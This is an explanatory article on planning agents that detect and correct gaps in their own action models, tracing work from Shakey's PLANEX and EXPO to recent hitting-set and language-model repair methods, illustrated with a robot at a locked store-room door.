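# Planning agents that revise their own action and world models during a task

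## What a planning agent's model contains and how it can be incomplete

A planning agent is a computer program, sometimes one that controls a robot, that works out a sequence of actions before carrying them out. It plans using a model, which describes the situations that can arise, the actions the agent can take, and what each action changes. Research on such agents goes back to around 1970 and STRIPS, an early robot planner whose notation the field still uses. Usually people write the model and the agent only uses it, but some agents can detect during a task that the model is wrong or incomplete and then correct or extend it themselves.

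Planning agents need to revise their models because complete models are often very hard to write. As Weber and Bryce point out in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, people make mistakes or do not know enough about the domain. An agent that cannot change its model gets stuck where the model is inadequate or acts on false beliefs, but one that can change it is harder to predict. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025) note in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that an incorrect model can in the extreme case cause safety problems, and that a correction that makes one plan possible can unexpectedly rule out others.

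### Facts, operators and plans

Most work on correcting models uses classical planning, the simplest form of the problem. Its smallest building block is the predicate, a property or relation that the agent can represent as true or false, such as locked(d), where d stands for any door. Replacing d with a particular door gives a fact. With m packages and n locations, a model can use the single predicate at(p, l) instead of listing m · n separate facts.

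Let F be the set of all facts that the model can express. A state is the subset of F containing the facts that are true at a given moment. Any fact outside that subset counts as false. This convention is called the closed-world assumption, and it means the modeller doesn't have to list false facts.

An operator is the model's description of an action. Bercher and colleagues write it as four sets of facts: pre⁺, which must hold beforehand; pre⁻, which must not hold; eff⁺, which the action makes true; and eff⁻, which it makes false. The operator is applicable in a state s exactly when pre⁺ ⊆ s and pre⁻ ∩ s = ∅. Applying it gives the successor state

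s′ = (s ∖ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

that is, the old state minus the deleted facts, plus the added ones. Every fact that the operator does not mention stays as it was. If opening a door also sets off an alarm and the operator's author left that out, then as far as the planner is concerned there is no alarm.

The operators form the agent's action vocabulary, and predicates and operators together form the planning domain. A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal g, which is a set of facts. A plan is a sequence of operators in which each one is applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce, and the final state contains all of g. The formalism is old, but recent work such as *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) still uses the same successor rule.

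The standard language for writing such models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. According to the textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), PDDL appeared in 1998 for a planning competition and has not changed since 2008. A PDDL model has two parts (*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, 2025). The domain definition contains the object types, predicates and operators, and the problem definition contains the particular objects, initial state and goal.

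Classical planning keeps its models simple by assuming that the sets of states and actions are finite, that the world changes only when the agent acts, that every action has a single certain outcome, and that the agent always observes the full current state. Ghallab and colleagues concede that few if any real environments satisfy all of these assumptions. They argue that such models can still be useful, since they are much simpler to build and use than the alternatives and their errors may be tolerable if rare and mild.

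The operators are also far more abstract than a robot's motor actions. An operator for opening a door may specify only that the door is open afterwards. The executor, the low-level controller that carries the operator out, has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it, pull while backing away, and let go. The modeller chooses how much detail to leave out. In the lecture slides *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a service robot's operator for going from a room to the hall omits the door.

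### A robot outside a locked store room

Suppose a robot stands in a hall and has to get into a store room. Its model has three facts, in(hall), in(store) and isopen(door), and two operators:

```
open(door)
  must not hold:  isopen(door)
  adds:           isopen(door)

enter(store)
  must hold:      in(hall), isopen(door)
  adds:           in(store)
  deletes:        in(hall)
```

In PDDL, with a variable ?d so that it covers any door, the operator for opening looks like this:

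```
(:action open
  :parameters (?d - door)
  :precondition (not (isopen ?d))
  :effect (isopen ?d))
```

The initial state is {in(hall)} and the goal is {in(store)}. Since isopen(door) is absent from the initial state, it counts as false, so open(door) is applicable and produces {in(hall), isopen(door)}. Now enter(store) is applicable. It deletes in(hall) and adds in(store), leaving {isopen(door), in(store)}. That state contains the goal, so the plan is open(door), then enter(store).

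But the real door is locked, and the key hangs on a hook beside it. What is wrong with the model depends on what else it contains.

The model may already have the predicate locked, because the operators for the building's cupboards use it, and the robot's sensors may correctly report locked(door). The model then has a *missing precondition*. Because open(door) does not require the door to be unlocked, the planner returns the two-step plan and the robot pulls at a door that does not move. Adding "not locked(door)" to the preconditions of open(door) fixes this. Such gaps are hard to avoid altogether, because the door must also not be jammed, painted shut, or blocked by a crate on the other side, and nobody can list every such condition. John McCarthy identified this as the qualification problem in 1977.

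The model may instead have no predicate for whether the door is locked, as in the version written out above. A *missing predicate* is a deeper gap because locked and unlocked doors then correspond to the same state, {in(hall)}, and no precondition built from the three available facts can tell them apart. Assuming that the agent observes the full state doesn't help, since that assumption covers only the facts in the model. A robot that has the predicate but cannot see the lock is better off, because it can at least plan to try the handle and find out. To add the predicate, the robot also needs a way to determine from its sensor readings whether the new fact holds.

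Once the robot has both the predicate and the precondition, its model no longer contains an error about opening doors, but the robot has no plan, since no operator deletes locked(door). The *missing operator* is unlock(door), which requires locked(door) and holding(key) and deletes locked(door). This small model also lacks the predicate holding, the key as an object, and an operator for taking the key off its hook. Each new operator needs an executor as well. In *SPOTTER*, a system for inventing operators, Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2021) study an agent that has neither the operator nor the executor and must come up with both. They call a task like this one solvable but not plannable, because some sequence of movements would get the robot inside but no sequence of its operators does.

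The closed-world assumption can lead to the same failed pull even when the model's operators are complete. Suppose the model has the predicate locked and the right precondition, but the initial state omits locked(door). The planner then treats the door as unlocked when it should treat this as unknown, and the robot acts on the error. Ghallab and colleagues call the assumption too restrictive for an agent in an open world. Sarathy and colleagues relax it by letting a state leave some facts undecided. Each of their operators lists the facts it is known not to change, and any other fact that its effects do not settle becomes unknown. For example, after the robot puts down a ball, it is unknown whether the ball blocks a door. This helps when the truth of a fact is in doubt, but not when the model has no predicate for a property, because then there is no fact to mark as unknown.

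### Two ways to reach an impasse

An impasse is the point at which the agent cannot continue with its current model. It can occur before the agent takes any action, when the planner searches every state it can reach and finds none that contains the goal. This happens if the model includes the precondition but has no unlock(door) action, so the robot does not move.

It can also come in the middle of a plan, when an action does not have its predicted effects. How soon the agent detects this depends on what it checks. Ghallab and colleagues give a simple procedure, Run-Plan, that observes the state before each step and returns failure if the next action is not applicable. This works at the store room, where isopen(door) is still absent after the failed pull and enter(store) requires it, so the procedure stops. But Run-Plan checks only the next action's preconditions, not the last action's effects.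 If opening the door had been the final step, the procedure would have returned success with the door still shut, unless someone had added a goal test (the book supplies the line for it). SPOTTER includes such a test. It starts learning when the planner finds no plan, when the next operator in a plan is inapplicable, or when a plan ends without reaching the goal.

The agent cannot tell from either form of impasse which part of the model is at fault. The failed pull, for example, may not be due to the model at all. Nau's list of things that can go wrong for a service robot includes a gripper that slips on the doorknob, a locked or broken door, and a navigation error that takes the robot to the wrong room. If the gripper slipped, the agent should try again and leave the model unchanged. Even if the model is at fault, several corrections are compatible with one failure. The agent could add the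 precondition about the lock. It could delete isopen(door) from the effects of open(door), concluding that pulling never opens this door. Or it could require in(store), assuming that the door opens only from inside. All three fit the observation equally well, but only the first is correct. Bercher and colleagues note that many corrected models usually satisfy the same constraints, and that there has been too little research on which to prefer.

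When no plan exists, the agent has even less evidence about what is wrong, since a failed search adds no observation of the world. An operator may be missing, or an existing operator may lack an effect or have a precondition that is too strict. The initial state may omit a true fact, which the planner then treats as false under the closed-world assumption. The goal may also be impossible in reality, in which case the model is fine. The failure alone does not show which of these is the cause, but researchers have developed methods for narrowing down the possibilities, mostly since 2010.

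### Replanning, repair and expansion

Replanning is the response to an impasse during acting that takes the least work, and it leaves the model unchanged. The agent needs only one observation of the current state, which it gives to the planner as a new initial state to get a new plan. In PDDL terms, only the problem definition changes. Replanning is the right response when something has happened that the model can describe, for example when a passer-by shuts the door just as the robot reaches it. Ghallab and colleagues describe one procedure that replans before every action and another that replans only when a simulation shows that the rest of the plan will fail. They also discuss plan repair, which leaves the model unchanged too. It patches the old plan and keeps as much of it as possible, perhaps because the agent has made commitments to others that would be hard to cancel.

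Replanning doesn't help the robot at the locked door. The state is still {in(hall)} and the operators are the same, so the planner returns the same plan and the robot pulls the handle again. An exercise in the textbook describes a similar loop, in which a container falls off a robot every time it drives from one location to the other. The planner always returns the shortest plan, so the robot endlessly goes back, reloads the container, and loses it again.

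To break such a loop, the agent must revise its model. One form of revision is model repair, which here means changing the preconditions or effects of operators already in the model, though usage varies and Bercher and colleagues also count adding new actions as repair. The current state alone is not enough for repair, so the agent needs records of what held before an action, which action it took, and what held afterwards, for successes as well as failures. If open(d) has worked on every door where locked(d) was absent and failed on every door where it was present, the agent can infer that open(d) is missing a precondition that locked(d) be absent. According to *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023), a change in the environment that the designers did not foresee tends to affect only a few elements of a model, and only those need updating.

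Model expansion adds operators, predicates or types of object that the model did not have. One sign of a missing predicate is that the same action led to different results in what the model describes as the same state. For example, a door might open on Monday but not on Tuesday, while the model describes both states identically because it has no predicate for whether the door is locked. A weak gripper can produce a similar pattern, so the agent also has to check whether the failures are systematic. A locked door fails to open on every attempt until someone unlocks it, whereas a weak gripper fails now and then.

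Even a long record of the agent's usual actions may contain no clue that an operator is missing. If a robot's model has no operator for turning a key, it makes no prediction about turning one, so observing the robot's existing actions can't prove the model wrong. The evidence has to be a change that no operator in the model accounts for. The robot might see a person unlock the door, be told about keys, or try unfamiliar movements until one works.

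Reinforcement learning is the main method for learning by trial and error in this way. At each step the learner takes an action in its current state, then receives the next state and a numerical reward. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. The learner doesn't need a planning domain to start. A robot that received a reward only for being inside the store room could in principle learn to take the key and turn it. But Sarathy and colleagues write that this kind of learning can take millions of attempts, and that the policies often do not transfer easily to other tasks. A policy also lacks the stated preconditions and effects of an operator, so a planner cannot combine it with other actions to reach a different goal.

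## Learning by trying: operator correction and robot affordances, 1970s to 2000s

### Execution monitoring on Shakey

The first robots that planned had to cope with actions that went wrong. *Shakey the Robot* describes the best known of them, a mobile robot that the Artificial Intelligence Center at SRI, a research institute in California, worked on from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out and checked before each action how much of the plan still applied.

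To do this, PLANEX worked out which facts the remaining steps depend on at every point in the plan. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, calls such a set of facts a kernel. Suppose the plan consists of the actions a₁ to aₙ and the goal is g. Leaving aside facts that must *not* hold, PLANEX computes the kernels backwards from the goal:

Kₙ₊₁ = g

Kᵢ = pre⁺(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ ∖ eff⁺(aᵢ))

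The kernel Kᵢ before action aᵢ contains the facts that aᵢ requires, plus any facts that later steps require and aᵢ does not supply. If every fact in Kᵢ is true, the plan from aᵢ onwards will reach the goal, as long as the operators describe the actions correctly.

For the two-step plan at the store room, K₃ is {in(store)}, K₂ is {in(hall), isopen(door)} and K₁ is {in(hall)}. PLANEX tests the last kernel first and works backwards until it finds one that is true, then executes the action that follows it. If a passer-by has already opened the door, K₂ is true and the robot skips the first step. If the gripper slipped, only K₁ is true and the robot tries the door again. When no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan. Many facts belong to several kernels, so PLANEX stores them in a triangular table that lets it test each fact only once.

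Fikes works through a task in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. Its model of the rooms has one box in the wrong place, omits another, and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. When the other box isn't where the model places it, the robot takes another picture and corrects the location. That box is already next to its target, so PLANEX omits the push. At the closed door the robot corrects the model again, and STRIPS finds a detour through another room.

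A year later, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) made recovery more flexible by replacing the particular rooms and boxes in a stored plan with variables. In one run with the real robot, a box blocked the door from the second room to the third. PLANEX found other values for the variables and sent Shakey through a fourth room instead, without a new plan from STRIPS.

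In these examples the robot revises facts, and even adds an object, but does not change its operators. This is a serious gap because the guarantee behind the kernels depends on the operators being right. At the locked door, K₁ is still true after a failed pull, so PLANEX's rule would have the robot keep pulling. Fikes and colleagues write that if an action consistently fails to produce a fact, the system could drop the fact from the operator's effects, restrict the operator's preconditions, or change the motor routine. But they add that "we offer no algorithms" for carrying out any of these changes. Repair also requires a record of earlier successes and failures, whereas PLANEX chose its next action from the current state alone.

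### Correcting operators by experiment

In *Learning by Experimentation*, Carbonell and Gil (1990) presented an algorithm called the operator refinement method and built it into PRODIGY, a planning system at Carnegie Mellon University. PRODIGY keeps a history of the operators it has applied, and when a prediction fails, it can carry out further actions just to find out why.

Their example is making a telescope mirror, which must be polished, reflective and parabolic. PRODIGY starts with four operators, for cleaning, polishing, aluminizing (coating with aluminum) and grinding. All but the cleaning operator are incomplete. PRODIGY cleans a piece of glass, aluminizes it, and is about to polish it. Polishing requires clean glass, but the glass is dirty, although PRODIGY's model still lists it as clean. Aluminizing is the only action taken since the cleaning, so PRODIGY adds to the aluminizing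 operator the effect that the glass is no longer clean.

PRODIGY cleans the glass again and polishes it, but the polishing fails although all its known preconditions hold. For comparison, it cleans and polishes a fresh piece of glass, and this works. The only difference between the two pieces is the aluminum coating, so PRODIGY gives the polishing operator a new precondition, that the object must not be reflective. It then polishes before aluminizing and produces a mirror. When it grinds the mirror into a parabola, it finds that both the polish and the coating are gone, and it adds these two effects to the grinding operator.

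What PRODIGY suspects thus depends on when the mismatch appears:

- If a fact that the model lists as true turns out to be false, some operator applied since the last check has an unknown effect. When there are several suspects, the agent applies them in experiments and checks the fact after each.
- If an action fails although all its known preconditions were true, the operator probably lacks a precondition. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which the operator worked and lists every difference from the current state. It then tries the operator again with half of the differences removed, and keeps halving until one is left.

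A wrong effect in the model could also explain a failed action. Perhaps polishing never polishes anything. Carbonell and Gil choose between the explanations using a principle they call "cognitive inertia", under which the method adds information to the model and withdraws it only when an inconsistency forces it to. At the store room, the robot would therefore look for a missing precondition of open(door) before it considered deleting isopen(door) from the effects. This is the right choice there only because the error is an omission. Carbonell and Gil leave models that contain false statements to further work. Their mirror workshop was also an easy environment, since a person who knew the domain stood in for the world and answered yes-or-no questions about it.

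In *Acquiring Domain Knowledge for Planning by Experimentation*, Gil (1992) tried to reduce the practical drawbacks of the halving search. Her system EXPO, also built on PRODIGY, plans the machining of metal parts. In one case, its grinding operator lacks the precondition that the machine must contain cutting fluid, which keeps the part from overheating. Grinding works on one part and fails on another, and the two situations differ in twelve facts. Some concern the part's size and material or the fluid in the machine, but others are irrelevant, such as a hole in a different part.

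Halving would find the missing precondition in about four experiments. But in the first one the planner has to bring about six facts at once, which may take a long plan and use up materials. The search can also fail if the operator lacks two preconditions. EXPO therefore ranks the candidates and tests them one at a time, using three heuristics:

1. *Locality.* Facts about objects that take part in the action come first. This reduces the twelve candidates to eight.
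2. *Generalization.* A real precondition must have held every time the action worked. Comparing all earlier successes leaves three candidates: the part is brass, its surface is saw-cut, and the machine has fluid.
3. *Structural similarity.* Operators that do similar things tend to have similar preconditions. Many other machining operators require fluid, only some have conditions on the material, and none has any on the surface, so EXPO tests the fluid first.

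EXPO then plans how to fill the machine, grinds again, and adds the precondition when this succeeds. Because the experiment has changed the state of the workshop, EXPO must also replan for its original goal. None of the heuristics uses knowledge about heat or friction. Gil regards this as an advantage, since nobody has to write or correct a causal theory as well.

To test EXPO, Gil took complete models, deleted parts of them at random, and used the complete versions to simulate the world. One of the two domains was an extension of Shakey's, with boxes, doors, locks and keys. In one version she removed 12 preconditions, about 20% of those EXPO could learn, including the requirement that a door be unlocked before the robot can open it. After 60 training problems EXPO had not recovered all the missing preconditions, but its plans for all 12 test problems worked.

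With half of the preconditions missing, only four of the twelve test plans worked after training, because EXPO had still not learned one precondition. No training problem had led to the failure that would have revealed it. Once EXPO met that failure in the test problems and learned the precondition, all twelve plans worked. An agent that learns only from failures in its own tasks can therefore perform well for a long time and still lack knowledge that its next task requires.

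The thesis also lists how many experiments EXPO needed for each failure. With half the preconditions missing, there were 17 failures, each with 56 to 87 candidates. Gil's figures add up to 89 experiments with all three heuristics and 728 with the candidates in their default order. Halving would have taken about six experiments per failure, or slightly over a hundred in all, so the heuristics need only slightly fewer experiments than halving. Their main advantage is that each experiment requires only one additional fact. The similarity heuristic also improved as the model became more complete. EXPO needed five experiments to learn that the key must be in the room to lock a door, and later only two to learn the same about unlocking.

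These results depend on Gil's assumptions that sensors are free of noise, actions always have predictable outcomes and nobody else interferes. A gripper that occasionally slips would invalidate the comparison the method relies on. Carbonell and Gil also mention that an experiment may endanger the robot or the person conducting it. They were only starting to investigate how to weigh this risk against what the agent would learn.

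### Starting without operators

LIVE, which Wei-Min Shen developed in the same years as EXPO, can start with an empty model, whereas EXPO needs a largely correct one. *Discovery as Autonomous Learning from the Environment* (Shen, 1993) represents LIVE's model as prediction rules, each consisting of a condition, an action and a predicted observation. If a chain of rules leads to the goal, LIVE executes it as a plan. Otherwise, it explores by taking an action with the prediction "false". Any observation contradicts that prediction, so LIVE can use whatever it observes to form a new rule.

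Shen's main test is a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three balls and three plates. The learner, LIVE, can pick up balls and put them down, see where each one is, and tell which of two is larger. It has to move all the balls to the third plate, but it doesn't know that a ball will pop off onto the table if the plate already holds a smaller one. LIVE begins by picking up the smallest ball and putting it on another plate. From this it forms two rules, one of which predicts that a ball in the hand will end up wherever LIVE puts it. It plans with these rules, moves the smallest ball to the third plate and tries to add the middle one, which lands on the table. Because its prediction failed, LIVE splits an overly general rule into narrower ones.

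When the same action has different results in situations that look identical, LIVE can define a new feature to distinguish them. *Rule Creation and Rule Learning Through Environmental Exploration* (Shen and Simon, 1989) describes this as discovering hidden features of the environment. For example, a learner that cannot perceive weight can define "heavy" objects as those that did not move when pushed. Similarly, a robot without the predicate "locked" could define a stuck door as one that stayed shut when pulled. The robot would then not keep pulling forever, but it would still know nothing about keys.

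Carbonell and Gil object that this takes a lot of work in larger domains. LIVE checks every predicate it has after each action, whereas PRODIGY checks only those that matter to the current plan, and LIVE must also determine the value of each new feature for every object. They concede that it gives the system a more powerful language. EXPO is efficient when people have already written most of the model, while LIVE is useful when they have written none of it. Shen continued this work with robots. *The Surprise-Based Learning Algorithm* (Ranasinghe and Shen, 2008) describes a robot that starts with no information about whether a given action will make it move or turn, and forms a new rule by trying the action and recording what changes.

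A learner can also avoid much trial and error by watching an expert. Xuemei Wang's OBSERVER, built on PRODIGY in the mid-1990s, learns operators from records of an expert's solutions and then refines them by practising on problems of its own. Because the records name every action, the system doesn't have to invent any. Its first guess at an operator's preconditions is everything that was true when the expert used the action. It then removes any fact that was absent in a later example where the action worked. Failures during practice help it identify which of the remaining facts are necessary. Wang tested OBSERVER on planning machining operations, as Gil had done with EXPO.

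### From operators to affordances

Roboticists faced a similar problem. To plan with a ball or a box, a robot has to know what it can do with the object, which depends on the robot's body as well as the object. The psychologist James J. Gibson had introduced the term affordance for what an environment offers an animal, good or bad. A ledge at an adult's knee height affords sitting to the adult but not to a toddler. Gibson held that animals perceive such possibilities directly, without first recognizing the object.

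*Affordances in psychology, neuroscience and robotics* (Jamone, Ugur and colleagues, 2016) surveys how the concept spread to other fields. The concept changed when robotics adopted it. *A computational model of object affordances* (Montesano, Lopes and colleagues) treats affordances as an internal representation that an agent acquires by observing what its actions do to objects with certain properties. This drops Gibson's direct perception but keeps his point that affordances are relative to the agent. It also means a program can learn affordances, as relations between objects, actions and effects.

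The same group, based in Lisbon, had put this into practice on a humanoid robot. In *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks* (Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, 2007) and *Learning Object Affordances* (Montesano, Lopes and colleagues, 2008), the robot learned by handling objects. It had three ready-made actions, grasp, tap and touch, which it used on balls and boxes of various sizes and colours. Before each action, it recorded the object's shape, size and colour. Afterwards, it recorded effects such as how fast the object had moved and how long the hand had been in contact with it. The robot sorted these measurements into a few categories, such as small, medium and large.

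From these records it learned a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are variables (here the action, the object's features and the effects) and whose arrows show which variables directly depend on which. The network represents the probability of any combination of values as a product with one factor for each variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The parents of a variable are the nodes with arrows leading to it. Learning starts with a search over possible graphs for one that accounts well for the records, and counting then gives the probabilities. If colour makes no difference to what happens, the search can leave out any arrow from colour to the effects. Montesano and colleagues stress that the model can in this way cope with irrelevant information and with uncertain outcomes. EXPO, by contrast, needs outcomes to be certain.

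The following figures are invented, to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the robot has tried each action 20 times on a ball and counted how often the ball rolled away fast. Adding one to the count of each of the two outcomes, so that an outcome the robot has never seen does not get a probability of zero, gives these estimates:

| Action on a ball | Fast | Not fast | Estimated P(fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
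| Tap | 16 | 4 | 17/22 ≈ 0.77 |
| Touch | 5 | 15 | 6/22 ≈ 0.27 |
| Grasp | 2 | 18 | 3/22 ≈ 0.14 |

To predict what a tap will do to a ball, the robot reads off 0.77. To make a ball roll away fast, it compares the rows and chooses the tap. It can also reason backwards from an effect to the action behind it. If it sees a ball roll away fast after someone else has handled it, and all three actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a tap as

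P(tap | fast, ball) = 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.65

Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *Affordances, development and imitation*, used this kind of inference for simple imitation games. The robot watches a person's demonstration, works out what happened, and picks an action, not necessarily the one the person used, that is likely to have the same effect.

The network works much like an operator, with the object's features as preconditions and the predicted changes as effects, with a probability attached. But it covers one action at a time, and a plan needs a description of the resulting state from which the next action can start. In Uğur's doctoral thesis, *Sağlarlık Öğrenimi İçin Gelişimsel Bir Çerçeve*, mobile and manipulator robots used learned affordances to make plans, monitor them and take corrective action in tasks such as clearing a table and transporting objects. The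 robots combined the kind of monitoring that PLANEX did for Shakey with a model they had learned themselves.

### What the designers had fixed

In almost all of this work, the designers decided beforehand what the agent could perceive and which basic actions it could take. Gil explicitly assumes that the planner already has the attributes it needs. If it doesn't, the missing precondition cannot appear in the list of differences between success and failure. EXPO then works through its candidates, reports to the user that a precondition is missing and that it cannot find it, and continues with its plan.

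EXPO could add operators in a limited way. When its only drilling operator called for a high-helix drill bit and none was available, it could copy the operator, substitute another kind of bit, and work out the preconditions by trial. Gil implemented the method but simulated the experiments by hand. The new operator used only predicates and object types that were in the model from the start. LIVE extended its model the most, because its hidden features are new terms, but it could build them only from the percepts, actions and logical symbols it began with.

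The affordance learners had the same restriction at the level of motor actions. The Lisbon robot could learn that tapping a ball makes it roll. But because its actions did not include twisting, it could never have learned that a jar's lid unscrews, however many jars it tapped, touched and grasped.

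## Repairing a faulty planning model, 2010 to 2026

EXPO and LIVE found errors in their models by acting. Since about 2010, researchers have also treated repair as a search through possible edits to the model, which can be done before the agent acts. The search needs a condition that the repaired model must meet. The weakest useful condition is that some plan for the task exists. A stronger one is that a particular plan known to work in reality also works in the model.

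### Excuses and missing effects

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) worked with a household robot whose sensors often failed. If the vision system missed an object needed for the task, the planner found no plan, and the robot could not tell its user why. They defined an excuse as a change to the initial state that would make the task solvable. An excuse may add objects but not delete any. It also may not change a fact that could contribute to the goal, since otherwise the easiest excuse would be to assume that the goal had already been achieved.

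Most unsolvable tasks have many excuses, so Göbelbecker and colleagues rank them. An *acceptable* excuse contains no unnecessary changes. A *good* one addresses the root cause. Suppose the store room is locked and the robot's model has an operator for unlocking doors but contains no key. "If the door were unlocked" is a poor excuse, because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had a key. "If there were a key in the hall" is better. Sometimes excuses form a circle, as when each of two keys lies behind the door that the other one opens. Any excuse in the circle then counts as good. A *perfect* excuse is the good one with the lowest cost, given a cost for each kind of change.

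The researchers find excuses with an ordinary planner by adding operators that change the initial facts. The planner can use these operators only before the first real action, and each carries such a high penalty that the planner uses as few as it can. The first steps of the resulting plan are the excuse, and the rest is what the robot would do if the excuse were true. On benchmark problems from which the researchers had deleted facts, a fast search that doesn't guarantee the lowest total penalty found most excuses within seconds, though storage problems took up to several minutes.

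Göbelbecker and colleagues leave the operators unchanged because there are far more possible changes to operators than to the initial state. They concede that changing operators may be better in some cases, such as when the robot has no unlock(door) operator. That robot could report that it would get in if the door were unlocked, which helps if someone nearby has a key, but its model would still lack the operator.

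Changing the initial state also fails when the error comes back. Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, in *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (2023), give the example of a robot barman whose operator for cleaning a glass lacks the effect that the glass is clean. Declaring the glass clean at the start helps only until the robot uses it. Their method again turns the repair into a planning problem, but the extra steps now edit operators. After each action, the planner may insert a "fix" step, which adds a predicate to that action's operator as an effect, and then a "close" step, which prevents further additions to that operator. The planner can still apply the added effect whenever the operator appears later in the plan. The finished plan reaches the goal and includes the list of repairs.

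Because a fix can add almost any fact, the planner could make the goal an effect of some action. Gragera and colleagues discourage this by assigning a cost of 30 to the first fix to an operator, 250 to a further fix to the same operator, and an extra 150 if the new fact is a goal. They tested the method on seven domains after deleting one to four effects. A fast planner solved 89.56% of the tasks within half an hour, and a planner that guarantees the lowest cost solved 55.03%. In a gold-mining domain whose goal is a single fact, adding that fact was often still the lowest-cost repair, and only 10 to 30% of the proposed effects were correct. The researchers acknowledge that a repair based on one problem may fit only that problem.

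### Repairing a model with a plan that works

A person who writes a planning model often knows at least one plan that ought to work. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) uses such a plan like a test case in programming. If the plan fails in the model, the algorithm looks for the smallest set of edits that makes it succeed.

Suppose now that the door to the store room is unlocked, but the author of the model has left open(door) without its effect, isopen(door). The operator enter(store) still requires that fact, so the plan "open, enter" works in reality but not in this model. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

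1. It runs the plan in the model until it reaches an action whose preconditions do not hold. Here enter(store) fails because isopen(door) is false.
2. It lists every single edit that could remove the obstacle. It can delete the precondition, add the missing fact to the effects of an earlier action, or, if an earlier action deletes the fact, remove that deletion. This list is a *conflict*, and any successful repair must include at least one edit from it.
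3. It computes a minimum hitting set, the smallest set of edits that contains at least one from every conflict found so far. It applies these edits and runs the plan again, and if another action fails, it adds a new conflict and repeats the step.

At the store room, the first conflict contains two edits:

C₁ = {add isopen(door) to the effects of open(door), delete isopen(door) from the preconditions of enter(store)}

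Either edit is a minimum hitting set and makes the plan work. More plans can break the tie. If the model has another operator, for pushing a crate through the doorway, which also requires isopen(door), then the working plan "open, push" produces a second conflict:

C₂ = {add isopen(door) to the effects of open(door), delete isopen(door) from the preconditions of push(crate)}

Only the missing effect of open(door) is in both sets, so the smallest repair is now also the correct one.

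Lin and colleagues require a smallest set of changes because otherwise any model could be repaired trivially, by deleting the preconditions of every action in the plan and making the goal an effect of the last one. They tested the algorithm on 5,460 pairs of a flawed model and a plan, and it took under half a second on all but one. Of the repairs it returned, 72.63% recovered an error the researchers had inserted, compared with 76.43% when they used several plans per model. They don't regard these percentages as a measure of success, because in practice a modeller doesn't know the true errors and can only judge whether a proposed repair looks right.

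Having a plan also makes the problem easier in theory. Without one, deciding whether any repair makes a task solvable is PSPACE-complete, according to Bercher and colleagues, who cite the work on excuses. This is as hard as classical planning, since checking a candidate repair requires searching for a plan. The result assumes a limit on how many new objects an excuse can add. Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that without this limit, no algorithm can always decide whether an excuse exists for models with variables, because the new objects could act as the memory of an arbitrary computer program.

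When a plan is given, the question is whether at most k edits to the model can make the plan work. Songtuan Lin and Pascal Bercher proved in 2021 that this problem is NP-complete for propositional models, which have no variables. A computer can quickly check a proposed set of edits by running the plan, but finding the set may take very long in the worst case. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, but nobody has proved it.

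### Plans that should fail

One of the two single edits at the store room is dangerous. If the algorithm deletes isopen(door) from the preconditions of enter(store), the robot's model allows it to walk through closed doors. The planner will then drop the first step, because "enter" alone reaches the goal in one fewer action.

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, extended the method to use counter-examples. Besides plans that must work, the user can supply plans that must fail, each with the action at which the failure has to occur. They consider this realistic for robots, since a failed attempt to pick something up shows which action was at fault. If "enter" has to fail at its first step, only one of the two repairs is left:

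| Repair | "open, enter" | "enter" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Add isopen(door) to the effects of open(door) | works, as it should | fails, as it should |
| Delete isopen(door) from the preconditions of enter(store) | works, as it should | works, but should fail |

Lin and colleagues define a counter-example as a plan that works in the flawed model but not in reality, so "enter" alone would become one only after someone had made the wrong repair and the robot had walked into the door. The algorithm would then need two edits, one to restore the precondition and one to add the missing effect. One edit isn't enough, because as long as open(door) changes nothing, enter(store) is applicable either in both plans or in neither. The example also shows why counter-examples require a wider choice of edits. The 2023 algorithm had no reason to add preconditions, since adding one can never help a plan to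 work, but it is often the natural way to make a plan fail.

Even with counter-examples, the smallest repair is not always the right one. Since an edit that allows one plan may exclude others, the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the agent's behaviour changes. Bercher and colleagues suggest comparing the sets of plans that the old and new models allow, but this can take a great deal of computation. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (2024), note that a search treats all edits that meet its condition as equally likely, whereas people do not. They tried using a language model to pick the likelier ones. A person can guess from the name open(door) that the door is open afterwards, but the hitting-set algorithm does not use the meanings of names.

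### Repair by language model

In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Bavandpour and Bercher (August 2026) tested how well language models repair planning models without help from a symbolic algorithm. They used 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the older GPT-4o. The language models had to correct 12 standard domains into which researchers had inserted errors. In one condition, the language model received only the flawed domain and had to infer the intended operators from their names. In the other, it also received the plans that should work and those that should fail.

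Bavandpour and Bercher measured the F₁ score and the test pass rate. The F₁ score shows how closely the proposed edits match the true corrections. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed edits that are correct) and recall (the share of true corrections that the model proposes). The test pass rate is the share of supplied plans that work or fail as they should in the repaired domain.

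| Method | F₁ | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting-set algorithm | 0.49 | 1.00 |
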